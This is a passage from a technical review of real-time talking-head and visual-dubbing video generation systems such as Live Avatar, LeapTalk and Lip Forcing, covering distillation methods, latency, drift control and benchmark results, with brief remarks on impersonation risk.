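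The average runs over student outputs, noise samples and noise levels, and the weight w_t keeps the corrections at a similar size across noise levels. The formula becomes easier to read after substituting the definition of the score, because x_t cancels:

s_fake − s_real = α_t · (μ_fake − μ_real) / σ_t²

Training moves against the gradient, so it shifts the student's output in the direction μ_real − μ_fake. The program adds noise to the student's video, uses both networks to restore it, then moves the video towards the teacher's restoration and away from the tracker's. If the teacher restores crisp teeth and the tracker restores smeared ones, the student's next videos will have slightly crisper teeth. When the two restorations agree, the gradient is zero.

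The added noise is necessary because, early in training, the student's outputs look so unlike real video that the teacher has no useful score for them. With enough noise, the two overlap. The tracker is necessary because the teacher's score alone would pull every output towards the nearest typical example. Yin and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which the real data formed two clusters. With the teacher's score alone, all the outputs collapsed onto one point. Adding the tracker spread them out, but they still left out the second cluster, because the divergence does not penalise the student for missing part of the real data. A penalty that tied the student to some of the teacher's precomputed outputs then recovered both clusters.

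Training Live Avatar this way means holding three networks of 14 billion parameters in memory. The second stage ran for 2,500 steps, and the whole training took about 500 GPU-days. The distilled model needs four passes per chunk, down from 80 in the original. Lip Forcing, by Cho and colleagues, and LeapTalk, by Zhang and Liu, apply distillation to talking faces in other ways.

### One GPU for each denoising step

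Four passes through such a large network are still too slow on one GPU. In the first version of the paper, Huang, Guo and colleagues found that distillation raised the speed from 0.29 to 4.26 FPS on two GPUs, one of which handled decoding. Giving each denoising step its own GPU raised it to 20.88 FPS, with five GPUs in total.

In this pipeline, the first four GPUs each carry out one step on every chunk and pass the result to the next GPU, and the fifth runs the decoder. If each step takes 0.2 s, one GPU working alone would finish a 12-frame chunk every 0.8 s, or 15 FPS. Four in a row would finish one every 0.2 s, or 60 FPS, but each chunk would still take 0.8 s to pass through all four. As Huang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the pipeline does not shorten the wait for the first frame.

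The pipeline works only because of the noisy cache. In Live Avatar, each GPU keeps its own cache, containing only keys and values at the noise level it works on, so the second chunk can enter step 1 as soon as the first chunk leaves it. The GPUs send each other only the latents. If each chunk needed the clean version of the previous one, it could not start until that chunk had finished all four steps, and three GPUs would always be idle.

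A noisy history cache did slightly better than a clean one on the long recordings, scoring 4.73 against 4.44 for picture quality and 6.28 against 6.11 on Sync-C. Huang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the original video model learned to compare frames at the same noise level.

They also tried splitting each calculation across four GPUs, as Agarwal and colleagues later did at Runway, but reached only 5.01 FPS. Runway's short delays show that splitting can work well, so the poor result may come from this implementation or from the short chunks of a model designed for something else.

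A later version of the paper reports 45.2 FPS, more than double the earlier speed, after changes that included faster attention code and compiled models. Storing most of the network's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised the speed from 36.0 to 45.2 FPS with almost no change in quality. It also cut the memory needed on each GPU from about 80 GB to under 48 GB. The abstract lists the hardware as five H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, but the appendix lists H100s. On five H20s, a cheaper chip, the system ran at 18 FPS and took 3.12 s to produce the first frame.

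### What shorter chunks cost

The published time to first frame is 1.21 s. It covers denoising, decoding and a short wait for the next frame boundary, but not the time a live speaker takes to say a chunk's worth of speech. That explains part of the difference from the almost 1.9 s that Agarwal and colleagues measured. The 1.21 s also belongs to chunks of four latent frames. For the default of three, the paper's comparison of chunk lengths gives 0.94 s:

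| Latent frames per chunk | Speech covered at 25 FPS | Time to first frame | Sync-C | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 s | 0.40 s | 4.12 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 0.32 s | 0.67 s | 5.38 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 0.48 s | 0.94 s | 7.03 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 s | 1.21 s | 6.98 | 4.51 |

Going from three latent frames to one would save 0.32 s of waiting and 0.54 s of computing, but it cut Sync-C from 7.03 to 4.12 and left the faces almost motionless. Picture quality fell only a little, so a comparison of still frames would not show most of the damage. The trade-off may be less severe for other designs, since Runway's service generates four video frames at a time.

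It is harder to tell how much quality is lost by going from 80 passes to four. On 50 clips from AVSpeech, a collection of online videos of people speaking, Live Avatar did better than its parent model Wan-S2V, with an FVD of 502 against 642 and a Sync-C of 6.21 against 4.90. However, Live Avatar was trained on other AVSpeech clips, which may have given it an advantage.

Huang, Guo and colleagues also had 20 people rate videos from seven systems on a scale of 0 to 100, without knowing which system had made each video. Live Avatar scored slightly higher than Wan-S2V on how well the whole performance fitted the voice (86.0 against 85.2) and on consistency (93.2 against 92.0), but lower on naturalness (80.1 against 84.3). They attribute the lower naturalness score to distillation, which made the avatar move slightly too fast.

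The first version of the paper showed the opposite pattern, with 86.3 for naturalness and 80.6 for fit with the voice. The other six systems' ratings are the same in both versions, so Live Avatar's new scores may come from a separate round of rating. With so few raters, gaps of a few points are weak evidence in either direction. Four steps still seem to give quality close to that of 80 passes, and the most plausible loss is in the timing of movement.

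### The rolling sink frame

Self Forcing reduces drift over the length of the training clips, but Huang, Li and colleagues still saw quality decline in much longer videos. Drift also has causes other than the mismatch between training and use. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites earlier work in which colour shifts and blurring appeared even after that mismatch was gone. Live Avatar trains on clips of 84 frames (seven chunks), while a conversation can easily last hundreds of chunks.

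The sink frame is meant to hold the face in place over such lengths. It starts as the user's reference picture, but Huang, Guo and colleagues found two problems with leaving it that way.

A real photograph differs slightly in colour and exposure from anything the model generates. Every chunk attends to the photograph, so the same small difference repeatedly pushes the video in the same direction. Live Avatar therefore replaces the photograph with the model's own first output once the first chunk is ready.

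The other problem is that attention to the sink frame weakens as the video runs on if that frame stays at position 0. Transformers of this kind mark each frame with its position in time, and attention between two frames depends on the distance between them. The distance to a fixed sink frame soon exceeds anything in the training data. Live Avatar renumbers the sink frame at every chunk so that it always sits just ahead of the chunk in progress, at a distance that occurred in training.

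The team removed these measures one at a time and tested the system on the long recordings:

| Version | Picture quality | Sync-C | Subject similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.73 | 6.28 | 0.93 |
| Photograph kept as sink frame | 4.44 | 6.25 | 0.91 |
| Sink frame's position fixed | 4.71 | 6.29 | 0.86 |
| No noise in the history during training | 3.88 | 6.14 | 0.81 |

Training with a noisy history made the largest difference to both picture quality and similarity. Replacing the photograph mostly improved picture quality, while renumbering mostly improved similarity. Sync-C hardly changed in any of the tests.

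Huang, Guo and colleagues also generated videos 10,000 s long, almost three hours, by looping recordings of about seven minutes. Between the first and last ten seconds, the picture-quality score went from 4.77 to 4.76, Sync-C from 7.10 to 7.14 and similarity from 0.97 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the picture does not decay. It is weaker evidence that the result would pass for a person over three hours, because an avatar that attends to the same frame in every chunk can score well on similarity while repeating a narrow range of poses. The researchers warn that heavy reliance on the sink frame may cause trouble in complex scenes.

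### Other ways to limit drift

Smaller systems, most of which need only one GPU, have tried different remedies. REST, the end-to-end model by Wang and colleagues, also keeps a permanent anchor in its cache, but the anchor is always the original photograph, and the only other thing in the cache is the preceding chunk. Wang and colleagues tested REST on HDTF with each part removed in turn. Without the anchor, FVD worsened from 220 to 295 and the colours gradually degraded, while Sync-C barely changed (8.35 against 8.34). Without the preceding chunk, Sync-C fell to 6.91 and the movement jumped at the boundaries between chunks. The anchor therefore maintains likeness, while the preceding chunk maintains continuity. The test clips were under five seconds long, too short to show how REST would behave over several minutes.

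REST and its predecessor, READ, are fast because they use a smaller latent space. *READ* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressor in which each latent position covers 32 × 32 pixels across eight frames, so a clip of 81 frames at 512 × 512 takes 2,816 positions (16 × 16 × 11). Cho and colleagues' model has 21,504 even after merging every four, so attention in READ involves roughly 58 times fewer comparisons. READ's diffusion network needs 4.42 s for a 4.84 s clip, compared with 83.6 s for the older model Sonic. The two models have similar Sync-C scores (8.66 and 8.53).

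This strong compression makes lip sync harder because each latent frame covers 0.32 s of video, during which the mouth can take several shapes. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress the speech features at the same rate, so that each latent frame has a matching piece of speech.

READ keeps long videos consistent by overlapping neighbouring clips by one frame. At every denoising step, each clip copies that frame from the clip before, where it is already one step cleaner. This needs no extra computation, but all the clips are denoised together and none is ready until the end, so READ cannot stream. REST can stream, and its scores on HDTF are close to READ's, with a Sync-C of 8.34 against 8.66 and an FVD of 220 against 235. However, each REST chunk covers 24 video frames, so with a live voice the system has to wait 0.96 s for each chunk of speech, twice as long as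 Live Avatar.

*JoyStreamer-Flash* (2025) uses more denoising steps on the opening frames because all later frames build on them. It also adds noise to the previous frames that guide the movement, much as Live Avatar does with its history. AvatarForcing, by Cui and colleagues, works on a sliding window of four blocks. Each pass through the network finishes the first block and leaves the other three partly noisy, so the model can still revise them. Huang, Li and colleagues accept that such windows accumulate fewer errors, but object that they react late, because the system has partly decided the upcoming frames before a viewer sees the current one. This adds to the delay in a call but hardly matters for a recording.

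| Streaming system | Main protection against drift | Throughput | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Avatar | sink frame from its own output, noisy history | 45 FPS | 5 |
| REST | photograph and preceding chunk in the cache | about 27 FPS, decoder excluded | 1 |
| JoyStreamer-Flash | extra steps at the start, noisy previous frames | 16 FPS | 1 |
| AvatarForcing | sliding window of four blocks | about 29 FPS | 1 |

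These figures come from different GPUs, resolutions and model sizes (JoyStreamer-Flash has 1.3 billion parameters), so they don't rank the methods.

*StreamAvatar* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also anchors its video to the reference picture. It aims to generate gestures and body movement, whereas most interactive systems animate only the head and shoulders. The similarly named *Avatar Forcing* is a different system that uses diffusion forcing to generate head movements in response to the other person's speech, nods and laughter.

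*Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) casts some doubt on whether all this anchoring is necessary. It generates the voice and the picture together, and it distils a large model into a fast one without auxiliary mechanisms to stabilise training. A fixed-size memory keeps the video consistent. On one H200 it runs 33 times faster than its teacher, and it generates videos lasting minutes in real time, far short of Live Avatar's three-hour test.

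Huang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of impersonation and recommend access control and watermarking. But they have released Live Avatar to the public, so, as with Ditto, anyone who runs it themselves can skip both measures. At present the need for five data-centre GPUs is a bigger obstacle to live misuse, but a single 48 GB GPU is enough to generate recorded video slower than real time.

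## LeapTalk: producing each run of frames in a single step

Live Avatar makes four passes through a very large network for each chunk, so it needs five GPUs to run in real time. LeapTalk (August 2026) makes one pass through a network less than a tenth of that size. Its faster version reaches 200 FPS on a single H200. Zhang and Liu, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, say LeapTalk breaks the trade-off between latency and quality. Their tests give fair evidence that one step can match the quality of four. They did not measure the delay for a live speaker, which would be long because LeapTalk generates video in long chunks.

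### Starting from the portrait

A single pass from pure noise usually goes wrong because the network has to determine every detail at once. While developing AvatarForcing, Cui and colleagues cut Self Forcing, which trains a model on its own output, to one step per chunk and generated minute-long videos. Identity similarity averaged 0.40 over the full videos and 0.07 in their last part. AvatarForcing, which updates each block four times before releasing it, scored 0.90 and 0.86.

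LeapTalk does not start from noise. Most of what appears in a talking-head video is already in the portrait, so Zhang and Liu treat generation as a move from one picture to another. They connect the two with a Brownian bridge, a random path with fixed ends. If τ runs from 0 (the finished frame) to 1 (the portrait), a point on the path is

x_τ = τ · portrait + (1 − τ) · x_target + √(τ(1 − τ)) · noise

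The noise disappears at both ends and is strongest halfway, where its weight is 0.5. To generate video, the program starts at τ = 1, with a copy of the portrait in place of each new frame, and takes one full-length step:

x_target ≈ portrait − v

Here v is the network's prediction of the difference between the portrait and the new frame. That difference is small for the background and much of the face, so a poor prediction is less likely to lose the person's identity, though it can still spoil the mouth.

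Each 33-frame chunk begins with the last few frames of the previous chunk, which keep the movement continuous. The remaining frames start as copies of the portrait, so errors in appearance have less chance to build up, although the reused frames still carry some forward. Zhang and Liu also train the model on its own output, with up to two earlier chunks as history. In their plot of similarity to the portrait over time, LeapTalk's curve stays high and level while OmniAvatar's falls.

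### Learning from a teacher that uses noise

LeapTalk's teacher is an ordinary diffusion model that starts from noise, which complicates the training. Distribution matching distillation, which Live Avatar also uses, compares how the teacher and a tracker network restore the student's video after noise is added. The comparison is valid only if both networks work at the same noise level. In LeapTalk, the tracker follows the bridge and the teacher follows the straight line from video to noise, so the same value of t and τ means different amounts of noise.

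Zhang and Liu solve this by matching signal-to-noise ratios. The ratio is the squared weight of the new frame divided by the squared weight of the noise. They leave the portrait out of the calculation because the network already has it.

teacher: (1 − t)² / t²

student: (1 − τ)² / (τ(1 − τ)) = (1 − τ) / τ

Setting these equal and taking square roots gives (1 − t)/t = √((1 − τ)/τ), which rearranges to

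t = Φ(τ) = 1 / (1 + √((1 − τ)/τ))

At τ = 0.8, for example, the bridge mixes 0.8 of the portrait, 0.2 of the new frame and 0.4 of noise, so the student's ratio is 0.2² ÷ 0.4² = 0.25. The formula gives t = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2/3, where the teacher's mixture is one-third video and two-thirds noise and its ratio is also 0.25. Using t = 0.8 for the teacher would give 0.0625, a quarter of the student's ratio.

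The training algorithm in the paper's supplement reverses the bridge, putting the portrait at τ = 0, but keeps the same Φ. Read literally, it gives the student a ratio of 4 at τ = 0.8, compared with the teacher's 0.25. This is probably a notation error, since other lines of the algorithm match the version above, but anyone rebuilding the method should check it.

Zhang and Liu also apply guidance to the teacher during distillation, at a strength of 1.6, so the student learns to follow the speech closely and needs no second prediction when it generates video. Stronger guidance increases both head and lip movement, and they found that too much made the face move unnaturally.

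They then removed each component in turn from LeapTalk Pro, the higher-quality version:

| Version | FID | Sync-C | Sync-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LeapTalk Pro | 21 | 8.38 | 7.69 |
| No Brownian bridge | 217 | 7.16 | 11.05 |
| No matching of noise levels | 378 | 7.84 | 8.13 |
| No audio guidance | 162 | 4.34 | 10.21 |

Without the bridge, the face drifted and broke up into artefacts. Mismatched noise levels damaged the picture even more, blurring it, but had much less effect on lip sync. Without audio guidance, the lips followed the speech poorly and the movement became stiff.

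### How it compares with other models

Zhang and Liu compared LeapTalk with six other models on 80 clips from two collections, HDTF and CelebV-HQ, running all the models on one H200. The table shows four of the eight rows, with the HDTF score first in each pair.

| Model | Steps | FPS | FID | FVD | Sync-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableAvatar | 50 | 0.42 | 176 / 318 | 329 / 492 | 8.11 / 4.73 |
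| SoulX-FlashHead | 4 | 14.42 | 30 / 71 | 452 / 642 | 8.07 / 4.77 |
| LeapTalk Lite | 1 | 200 | 38 / 47 | 285 / 456 | 8.14 / 4.80 |
| LeapTalk Pro | 1 | 55 | 21 / 42 | 197 / 370 | 8.38 / 5.05 |

Pro leads on all three quality scores in both collections. FlashHead scored slightly better on an automatic rating of image quality on HDTF (6.60 against 6.53).

Some of the scores reported for competing models are hard to believe. On HDTF, Zhang and Liu report an FID of 871 for Hallo3 and 722 for EchoMimic. In *SoulX-FlashHead*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) report 16 and 9 for the same models, also on clips from HDTF. Different clips and cropping can shift these scores, but are unlikely to change them more than fiftyfold. Zhang and Liu may have run or scored the older models unsuitably, so LeapTalk's large lead over them is weak evidence that it is better.

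The comparison with FlashHead is more informative because the two systems differ mainly in method. Both start from the same video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and Liu trained LeapTalk on VividHead, a 782-hour collection of clips that Yu and colleagues assembled for FlashHead. FlashHead, from China's Soul AI Lab, starts each chunk from noise. During its distillation, the teacher receives the real preceding frames while the student receives only its own, so the teacher can correct the student when it drifts. When Zhang and Liu cut FlashHead to one step, its faces drifted noticeably, while LeapTalk's one-step results looked comparable to FlashHead's at four steps.

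Their preference study is less convincing. Thirty people, mostly students and academic staff, compared LeapTalk side by side with each competing model. They favoured LeapTalk in 91% to 98% of answers, depending on the model and the question. They preferred LeapTalk's lip sync to FlashHead's in 92% of answers, although the two models' Sync-C scores on HDTF differ by only 0.31. Zhang and Liu do not say how many videos each person watched, or whether participants knew which model had made each video.

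#### FlashHead's own speed figures

FlashHead also has a Lite and a Pro version, and Yu and colleagues report 96 FPS for Lite and 10.81 FPS for Pro. In their abstract they list one RTX 4090 as the hardware for Lite, but in their evaluation section they say they measured speed on an H20. The project page, Soul AI Lab's *Oracle-guided Generation of Infinite Real-time Streaming Talking Heads*, lists both speeds for an RTX 4090. Pro needs two RTX 5090 cards to run in real time.

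Zhang and Liu measured 14.42 FPS, which is close to the Pro figure, so they probably left out the version built for speed. FlashHead Lite runs at 96 FPS, close to LeapTalk Lite's 104 FPS on an A100. The comparison is rough because the cards differ, but the gap between the two fast versions is much smaller than the figures of 200 and 14.42 FPS suggest.

FlashHead trades lip accuracy for speed. Lite uses a more compressed latent space, and its Sync-C on HDTF is 4.21, against 5.73 for Pro, when both stream. Streaming also lowers the scores. Without it, Yu and colleagues measured 5.12 for Lite and 6.04 for Pro.

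### Has the trade-off gone?

LeapTalk has a smaller version of the same trade-off. Its Pro and Lite versions use different autoencoders, the networks that compress pictures into latents and decode them again. Pro takes about 18 ms per frame (55 frames per second) and Lite takes 5 ms. If nothing else differs, the heavier autoencoder takes up at least 13 of Pro's 18 ms, so further cuts in denoising could save at most about 5 ms per frame.

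The lighter autoencoder blurs fine detail, especially in the lips. On HDTF, FID worsens from 21 to 38 and FVD from 197 to 285, while Sync-C falls only slightly, from 8.38 to 8.14. According to Zhang and Liu, a second denoising step reduces the blur but loses part of the speed gain. They call the choice of autoencoder a "favorable efficiency-quality trade-off".

LeapTalk's results do not support the speedup of up to 15,000 times claimed in one of its figure captions. The slowest model timed, FantasyTalking, ran at 0.15 FPS, so the largest speedup in the table is 200 ÷ 0.15, or about 1,333 times. A 15,000-fold speedup would require a comparison model that took 75 seconds per frame.

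Speed also depends heavily on resolution. The main tests used 512 × 512 pixels. On an A100, LeapTalk reached 35 FPS at 768 × 768 and 14 FPS at 1024 × 1024, which is too slow for live video.

### What a live speaker would wait

LeapTalk generates video much faster than it plays. According to the supplement by Zhang and Liu, a 33-frame chunk plays for 1.32 s and takes 0.268 s to generate on an A100. With a live voice, waiting for the speech itself adds to the delay.

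The supplement gives generation times and frame rates for five chunk lengths. Multiplying the two gives the number of new frames, which is always five fewer than the chunk contains, so each chunk apparently reuses five frames from the one before. A 33-frame chunk therefore covers 28 new frames, or 1.12 s of new speech. The minimum delay for a live voice is the length of that speech plus the generation time:

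| Frames in chunk | New frames | New speech | Generation | Minimum delay | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.16 s | 0.09 s | 0.25 s | 45 FPS |
| 17 | 12 | 0.48 s | 0.15 s | 0.63 s | 82 FPS |
| 33 (default) | 28 | 1.12 s | 0.27 s | 1.39 s | 105 FPS |
| 49 | 44 | 1.76 s | 0.43 s | 2.19 s | 102 FPS |
| 65 | 60 | 2.40 s | 0.63 s | 3.03 s | 95 FPS |

The default chunk has the highest throughput, but its delay is more than five times that of the shortest chunk. The first chunk of a session has no earlier frames to reuse and may need the full 1.32 s of speech, which raises its delay to about 1.6 s. A faster GPU would reduce the delay only slightly. At 200 FPS on an H200, generation takes 0.14 s and the minimum delay is still 1.26 s, before transmission.

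LeapTalk on an H200 generates eight times as many frames per second as Runway's service, but its minimum delay with a live voice is about twice as long. Runway's model has 57 billion parameters and runs at 24.8 FPS, barely faster than playback. Agarwal and colleagues played recorded replies from a voice agent through Runway's public interface and found that the avatar's voice took a median of 0.56 s to reach a viewer. This includes transmission and 0.11 s added by their test equipment. A live voice might add up to 0.17 s, the length of one Runway chunk.

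Long chunks can delay the first frame even when a model is very fast. *No Distillation Needed* (2026) reports that ARTalk generates head motion about a hundred times faster than playback but takes 4.20 s to produce its first frame, because its 100-frame window requires 4 s of speech.

#### Why not use shorter chunks?

Going by the table, nine-frame chunks would cut the delay to 0.25 s and still run faster than playback, but lip sync would probably get worse, as it did when Live Avatar's chunks shrank. Zhang and Liu give no quality scores for shorter chunks.

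Chen and Liu (2025), in *DyStream*, ran a similar test on INFP, a chunk-based system they had to rebuild. It processed 32 frames at a time, and they retrained it to generate fewer new frames and use earlier ones as context. Sync-C fell from 6.89 for a full chunk to 6.64 with eight new frames, 5.34 with four and 1.72 with one.

Their own system, DyStream, generates one frame at a time and uses a fraction of a second of future speech. With no look-ahead, its Sync-C was 3.02. It rose to 5.98 with 20 ms, 7.39 with 60 ms and 7.67 with 80 ms, compared with 8.14 when the system could use the whole recording. A look-ahead of under a tenth of a second therefore recovers most of the lip accuracy. On an H200, DyStream generated the motion 34 ms after each packet of audio arrived, while the rebuilt INFP took about a second. Their frame rates were much closer, at 29 and 21 FPS. DyStream is fast partly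 because it generates a small motion code and warps the portrait to match, as VASA-1 and Ditto do.

LeapTalk would also have trouble with live speech because it uses features from wav2vec 2.0. Chen and Liu point out that the standard version of this encoder uses up to 1.28 s of later sound, and Zhang and Liu do not describe a version adapted to live audio. For FlashHead, Yu and colleagues address this by feeding the encoder the latest 8 s of sound each time, padded with silence at the start of a session. But FlashHead receives speech in fragments of about 1.32 s, so a live speaker would wait at least that long for it too.

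### Meituan's shorter delays

*LLIA* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a portrait-animation system designed to shorten the wait for the first frames. It adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 using consistency training, which teaches a network to jump from any noise level almost straight to a clean result, so the system needs only two denoising steps. It also stores the network's numbers in 8 bits and runs the decoder in parallel with the denoising.

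With four-frame clips on one RTX 4090D gaming card, LLIA takes 140 ms to produce its first frames at 384 × 384 pixels and 215 ms at 512 × 512. Its top speeds of 78 and 45 FPS are for 12-frame clips. The published timings for four-frame clips work out at about 40 and 27 FPS, which is still fast enough for real time.

The delays also leave out the time it takes to say the 0.16 s of speech that four frames cover. With that included, a live voice would appear on the generated face after about 0.30 s at the lower resolution and 0.38 s at the higher one. Both are much shorter than LeapTalk's 1.39 s, even on a cheaper card.

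LLIA uses four-frame clips only at the start of a reply and while the avatar is idle. It then switches to 12-frame clips because they look better and move more coherently. Each 12-frame clip needs 0.48 s of speech, and generating and decoding it at 384 × 384 takes roughly another 0.26 s. With a live voice, the delay would therefore grow to about 0.74 s unless the system kept to short clips.

The quality of the short clips is uncertain. Each frame uses only the speech before it, which reduces the delay but removes the look-ahead that helped DyStream so much. *LLIA* contains sample pictures and speed measurements but no lip-sync scores, so its lip accuracy can't be compared with LeapTalk's. In the samples, pictures made in two steps look much like those made in four, and those made in 25 steps are slightly sharper.

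### Synthetic voices wait less

Long chunks are less of a problem with a synthetic voice, whose speech usually arrives in bursts, as Kravtsov and colleagues observe. If a full chunk of speech arrived at once, LeapTalk's delay on an A100 would be close to its generation time of 0.27 s. For a person speaking live through someone else's face, the delay would still be the full 1.4 s or so.

LeapTalk is also easy to obtain. Its developers released it openly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a Hugging Face employee linked to a public demo running on free GPUs (*Demo for this model on Spaces*). LeapTalk runs in real time on one GPU, so hardware is less of an obstacle to live misuse than with Live Avatar.

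## Lip Forcing: changing the mouth in existing video in real time

LeapTalk and the other systems described so far have to generate a person's head movements from a photograph. Visual dubbing starts from footage that already contains them, so a model only has to redraw the mouth. Cho and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST and the company AIPARK, published Lip Forcing, a diffusion system for this task, in June 2026. They distilled a dubbing model with 14 billion parameters and 50 denoising steps into two students that need two steps per chunk. The smaller student has 1.3 billion parameters and generates 31.58 FPS on one H100, faster than the 25 FPS of the source video. The larger has 14 billion parameters and reaches 15.11 FPS, which is too slow for live use, but it provides most of the evidence that Lip Forcing looks good.

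### Filling in a masked mouth

Most dubbing models work by inpainting. Engineers hide part of each frame and train a network to fill the gap, using the rest of the face, a reference picture of the person, and the speech. Any video of someone talking can be used for training, because it contains both the speech and the correct mouth movements.

The weakness of this approach is that a network can fill in the masked area without using the audio. Cheeks, jaw and eyes move with the mouth, so the network can infer much of the hidden lip shape from the visible parts of the face. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this shortcut learning in *LatentSync*. They trained the same diffusion model with four sizes of mask. The lip-sync score Sync-C was 2.5 with the smallest mask and 6.7 with the largest, which left the least of the face visible.

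LatentSync, from ByteDance and two universities, counters the shortcut by covering the face with a mask of fixed shape and position, because a mask that followed the jaw would show how far the mouth was open. The program first rotates and scales every face to a standard position so that one mask fits all frames.

Training also includes a penalty from SyncNet, the network used to compute the Sync-C score. SyncNet needs images, but the diffusion model works on noisy latents, so each training step turns the model's prediction into an estimate of the finished video, decodes 16 frames and penalises the model if they do not match the speech. With this penalty, Sync-C stayed between 8.3 and 9.1 for all four mask sizes.

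The quality of the penalty depends on the SyncNet that supplies it, which Li and colleagues found hard to train. Its error often stuck at 0.69, or −ln 0.5, the error of a network that outputs a probability of 50% every time. Larger training batches, 16-frame windows and a correction for recordings whose sound was already out of sync with the picture solved the problem. Accuracy on the HDTF collection of talking-head videos rose to 94%, from a previous best of 91%.

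LatentSync also penalizes flicker by comparing generated and real clips through a network trained on large amounts of video. This penalty improved FVD from 176 to 163. The system takes 20 denoising steps and ran at 3.23 FPS when Cho and colleagues timed it.

### The five inputs

To make a teacher for Lip Forcing, Cho and colleagues converted OmniAvatar, a portrait-animation model, into a dubbing model. They trained it for about a week on four H200s, using roughly 30,000 clips and both of LatentSync's penalties. Errors inside the masked region counted double. At each position in the latent grid, the model receives 65 numbers from five inputs:

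- the video it is generating, which starts as noise (16 numbers)
- the mask, a U shape over the mouth, chin and jawline (1 number)
- one reference frame from the same footage, repeated for every moment (16)
- the source video with the masked region blanked out (16)
- a further 81 frames of the same person from another part of the footage (16)

The blanked-out video sets the head position and lighting at every moment. The extra footage shows the person's teeth and how they usually move their mouth. The program adds the speech features directly to this combined input.

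The blanked-out video probably also reduces drift. Live Avatar and LeapTalk generate the whole picture, so errors anywhere in it can carry over to the next chunk. In Lip Forcing, real footage surrounds the mouth in every chunk, and only the masked area depends on the model's earlier output.

### Guidance improves lip sync and harms the picture

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the influence of the speech, and Cho and colleagues measured how this affects the mouth during denoising. They ran the teacher on ten clips, once with a guidance strength of 4.5 and once without guidance. After each of the 50 steps, they scored the mouth region in the model's current estimate of the finished video, using Sync-C and LPIPS. LPIPS uses an image-recognition network to measure how different two pictures look, and here it compared the generated mouth with the real one.

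Guidance improved lip sync but made the mouth look less like the person's own. Cho and colleagues also tried strengths of 3 and 6, and no setting was best on both scores. Guidance improved lip sync most in the middle of the process, at roughly steps 20 to 40.

The researchers then used the teacher to imitate a two-step model. It went from almost pure noise to a chosen step in one large jump, then made a second prediction from there. Each prediction could be made with or without guidance, which gave four combinations for each chosen step. The best compromise was to jump to around step 30 without guidance, then use guidance for the second prediction. This came close to the lip sync of full guidance and kept the mouth nearly as faithful as using no guidance.

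The order matters because appearance errors that guidance causes early on are hard to undo, whereas later training can still improve weak lip sync. The exact landing point matters less, since results were nearly the same between steps 25 and 32. The difference between 25 and 30 was not statistically significant, though a test on only ten clips could easily miss a small difference.

### The training recipe

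Cho and colleagues trained the students with distribution matching distillation, which Live Avatar also uses. The program adds noise to the student's video and moves the video towards the teacher's restoration of it. Cho and colleagues made three changes to this method based on the experiments.

**A guidance window.** The usual method applies the same guidance to the teacher at every noise level. Lip Forcing applies it only in the band where it helped lip sync most. If j is the teacher's step number that corresponds to the noise level, the guidance strength is

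s(j) = 4.5 if 20 ≤ j ≤ 40, and 1 otherwise

These steps correspond to values of t from 0.882 down to 0.555. A strength of 1 means no guidance.

The student generates each chunk in two steps. The first starts from almost pure noise (t = 0.999). The second, at step 30 (t = 0.769), starts from a mixture that is still about three-quarters noise and produces the finished chunk. The student uses no guidance because it has learned the effect from its teacher, so each step needs one prediction instead of two. A third pass stores the finished chunk in the cache for later chunks to use.

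**A SyncNet reward.** Leaving guidance off at most noise levels costs some lip sync. To recover part of it, the program multiplies each training correction by

w = exp(2 · R)

where R is the SyncNet confidence of the student's video. A video that scores one point higher counts about 7.4 times as much (e² ≈ 7.4), so the student learns mostly from its better-synchronised attempts. The program does not use SyncNet to work out how the pixels should change. This leaves the student less opportunity to learn tricks that raise the score without improving the lips.

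### What each change contributes

Cho and colleagues tested variations of the recipe on the smaller student. The first comparison changes only the teacher's guidance, except in the last row, which adds the reward:

| Teacher's guidance during distillation | Sync-C | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 7.13 | 138 |
| None | 6.14 | 121 |
| Only outside steps 20 to 40 | 6.98 | 127 |
| Only in steps 20 to 40 | 6.81 | 120 |
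| Only in steps 20 to 40, with reward | 6.88 | 119 |

Applying guidance only in the window from steps 20 to 40 recovered about two-thirds of the lip sync that guidance can add, without making FVD worse. Guidance outside the window raised Sync-C slightly more, from 6.14 to 6.98, but it covers about three-fifths of the noise levels, so the gain in lip sync seems to be spread fairly evenly across them. Steps 20 to 40 stand out because guidance there does no visible harm to the picture.

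The reward made little difference. It raised Sync-C by 0.07, but Sync-D, the companion score for which lower is better, got worse by 0.08.

The second comparison varies the denoising steps, using the window but no reward:

| Denoising passes | Later passes start at step | Sync-C | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6.81 | 132 |
| 2 | 13 | 6.79 | 135 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.95 | 125 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.81 | 120 |
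| 2 | 37 | 6.73 | 115 |
| 4 | 13, 25 and 37 | 6.81 | 118 |

A second pass that lands at step 13 gives a slightly worse FVD than a single pass. Landing later improves the picture but weakens lip sync a little. Two passes that land at step 37 beat four passes on FVD, so step 30 is a compromise between picture quality and lip sync. These scores come from 33 clips of about three seconds each, so differences of a few FVD points or a tenth of a point in Sync-C may be noise.

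Cho and colleagues studied only one teacher and do not claim that the same steps would suit another model. They recommend repeating the analysis for each new teacher.

### How fast it is

The main comparison uses the same 33 HDTF clips. Each model redraws the mouth to match the clip's own speech, which is easier than real dubbing.

| System | Steps | FPS | First frames | Sync-C | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
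| Real clips | – | – | – | 7.95 | – | – |
| Wav2Lip | – | 479.60 | 0.17 s | 8.56 | 24.15 | 385 |
| MuseTalk | 1 | 23.07 | 2.72 s | 7.94 | 9.68 | 127 |
| LatentSync | 20 | 3.23 | 6.29 s | 8.10 | 6.90 | 118 |
| Teacher, 14 billion | 50 | 0.38 | 213.72 s | 8.98 | 6.71 | 134 |
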